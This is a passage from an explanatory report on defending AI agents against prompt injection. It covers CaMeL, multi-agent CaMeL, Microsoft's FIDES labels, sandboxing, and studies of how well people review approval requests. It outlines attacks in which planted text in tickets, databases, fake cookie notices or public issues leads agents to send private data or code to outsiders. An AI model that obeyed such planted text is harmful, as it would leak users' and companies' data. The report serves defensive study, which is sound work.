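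4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The label on the summary reflects the ticket it came from.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that examines the requested action and the labels and allows or refuses it.

An instruction in the ticket to look up other customers has no effect, because the program has no such step and the ticket can't add one. But if the worker asks the assistant to write to an address given in the ticket, the plan is legitimate and a stranger still controls where the email goes. To prevent this, a policy can use the labels to refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

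Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole program before it runs, so that a company doesn't discover a problem when the agent is halfway through its work. A company might require that an agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. The software converts the program into a model of every path it could take and looks for one that breaks this rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which can then correct the plan.

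### What a fixed plan cannot prevent

Planted text can still make the summary false, and a warehouse manager might act on it. Planted text can also influence choices that the plan leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agents' plans contain many branches, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. An advertisement that imitates a cookie notice can trigger that branch and send the agent to the attacker's website, even though every step was in the plan. Labels help little because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

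Some tasks can't be planned completely in advance. In ForcedLeak, the salesperson asked the agent to answer a lead's questions, and a planner can't determine which records it needs without reading those questions.

The protection can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator included a summary of the database in its instructions to the messaging agent, which trusted everything in those instructions. An instruction planted in the database therefore became part of the messaging agent's plan, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Sentry's agent similarly passed a planted finding to Cursor. The paper proposes multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents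 separately and keeps the labels attached. In its benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL and never with multi-CaMeL.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested agents on a benchmark of 112 ordinary professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models write better plans. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by about three points more than CaMeL on average.

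Those figures cover only the fixed plan, because the researchers configured no policies for the labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies switched on, CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with either model tested. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its test but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59.

Both of those papers present competing designs, and *SecureClaw* ran an adapted version of CaMeL. Set-up also matters a good deal, since Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe in advance what each tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Even so, a company should expect a noticeable loss from a fixed plan and a larger one from strict rules about where data may go.

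### Labels in Microsoft's and GitHub's tools

In May 2026, Microsoft added a system called FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES uses labels without requiring a complete plan. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that FIDES marks each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Before a tool runs, ordinary code compares the labels of everything the model has read with what the tool accepts. An agent that has read a private file therefore can't post a public comment without approval, regardless of what prompted the attempt.

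Labels can also name the people who may read something. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya with unpublished sales figures and another from Marco, who wants to know them. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco the second. Anything the assistant writes after reading both may go only to people allowed to read both:

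{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The assistant therefore can't send Marco a reply on its own. This restriction addresses the weakness in search assistants such as Copilot and Rovo, which check what the employee may read but not what the author of an email may learn.

GitHub's MCP server can now label its results too, and GitHub's command-line assistant has experimental support for enforcing the labels. Microsoft says such a policy would stop the 2025 attack in which a public issue led an assistant to publish private code. The GitLost attack followed the same route, so the policy should stop it as well.

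These protections depend on accurate labels. FIDES treats an unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label a sales form gets no protection from what strangers write in it. GitHub's server labels everything from private repositories as trusted, including any customer message that an employee pasted there. A threat model that lists who can write to each field would give developers much of the information they need for labeling.

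### Permissions, networks and credentials

Most companies buy their assistants and can't redesign them, but they can usually decide what those assistants can access. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving an agent at most its user's permissions and then reducing them further. They also recommend replacing general commands with narrow ones. For example, a standard command for finding files can also run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should have a tool that only searches.

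Separating read and write permissions would have prevented the DNS change. It is less effective against data theft, because even a read-only tool such as Rovo's page opener can send data out in the address it requests.

Restricting network access limits theft even when nobody has noticed the planted text. A company can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that lets it contact only approved servers. As the attacks on Copilot showed, the list of approved servers should exclude services that fetch web addresses on others' behalf. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. OpenClaw's documentation, quoted in Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, says its sandbox "is not a perfect security boundary", although it does limit access to files and programs.

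Short-lived credentials help mainly after a theft. If the token stolen from Cline had expired within an hour, it would have been useless by the time of the unauthorized release. But planted text usually takes effect while the agent is working and its credentials are valid, so a short lifetime would not have stopped GitLost. Sophos also describes a tool that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory, which makes them harder to steal.

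### How well people review approval requests

Meta's rule, FIDES and many commercial agents rely on human approval when automated checks can't determine whether to allow an action, but evidence suggests that people review repeated requests poorly.

The largest experiment is Anthropic's, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

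Anthropic published the study to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they caught so few dangerous commands that people could catch several times as many at work and still miss many.

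Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests, although they may reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

Other research suggests that the quality of approval requests matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request gave users too little information, for example by showing a short command that ran a script but not what the script would do. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human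 Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only a one-line command.

Letting people write their own rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants with their own rules allowed 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which they approved individually when the agent asked. Only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision in advance, and the rest told the agent to ask each time. A firm rule against sharing private data would have blocked every overreach of that kind without blocking any necessary action.

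Even an attentive reviewer can miss an attack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. A request to send a spreadsheet to a supplier looks routine unless the reviewer knows that the agent has just added salaries to the file.

Human approval therefore works best when it is reserved for a few serious actions and the request shows what will happen and who wrote the text that prompted it. Requiring approval for agents' emails, as Salesforce does, is closer to this than requiring it for every command. A company can also test its reviewers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends occasionally showing them a harmless but wrong proposal, which the software blocks if they approve it. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

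Replacing a human reviewer with an automated check has limits too. Anthropic's check is a classifier, so an attacker can try to deceive it. Willison considers catching 95 percent of attacks a failing grade in web security. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Whether the restrictions remove too much

The main objection to all these restrictions is that they remove the abilities companies buy agents for. Paz made this argument about human approval, and the test results support a broader version of it. *The Same Zero* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) used AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents, while *Kairos* (2026) compared its defense with an undefended agent. The models and tasks differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

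| Source | Restriction | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Same Zero* | Tools chosen before the task starts | 86.6% | 25.0% |
| *AgentSys* | CaMeL, with an older and weaker model | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| *The Same Zero* | The paper's own checks on tool calls | 86.6% | 79.7% |
| *Kairos* | The paper's own checks at the system's boundary | 87.0% | 84.6% |

The newer designs lose far less, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 points from enforcing permissions outside the model. These are the designers' own results, though, and the attacks in such benchmarks are often weak. Checks written in ordinary code can also have bugs. For example, *The Same Zero* reports that its checks looked for a field called "recipient", while the benchmark's email tool used "recipients".

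Open-ended tasks remain harder to defend without making the agent less useful. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defenses on tasks that require the agent to adjust as it learns more, and every defended agent built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one. On open-ended tasks, *Kairos* kept nearly all of its agent's usefulness when nobody was attacking, but under attack the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks, compared with 55.5 percent without the defense.

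Microsoft replies that labels can give agents more freedom, because the software needs to ask a person only when an action would break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes measuring that freedom by counting the tasks an agent completes without human help. In *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to an agent's command line, the agent completed 88.2 percent of office-type knowledge tasks when it could ask for approval and 58.8 percent when every request was denied.

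Another reply is that some of the tasks these restrictions block were never safe. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites researchers who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". An agent that does whatever an error report recommends will fix some bugs faster, but it will also run a stranger's program if the report says to. No restriction can remove that danger and fully preserve the ability, because the software can't distinguish genuine reports from malicious ones.

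The objection that restrictions make an assistant less useful is weakest for assistants with narrow jobs. A sales agent loses little if it can open only the lead under review, and so does a log assistant if it can't run commands. The objection is strongest for coding agents, whose users want them to read widely and act on what they find. A company could let a coding agent investigate and write a fix in a sandbox without valuable credentials, then have a person review the finished change before it reaches a live system. The reviewer would make one decision about the whole change instead of dozens about single commands.
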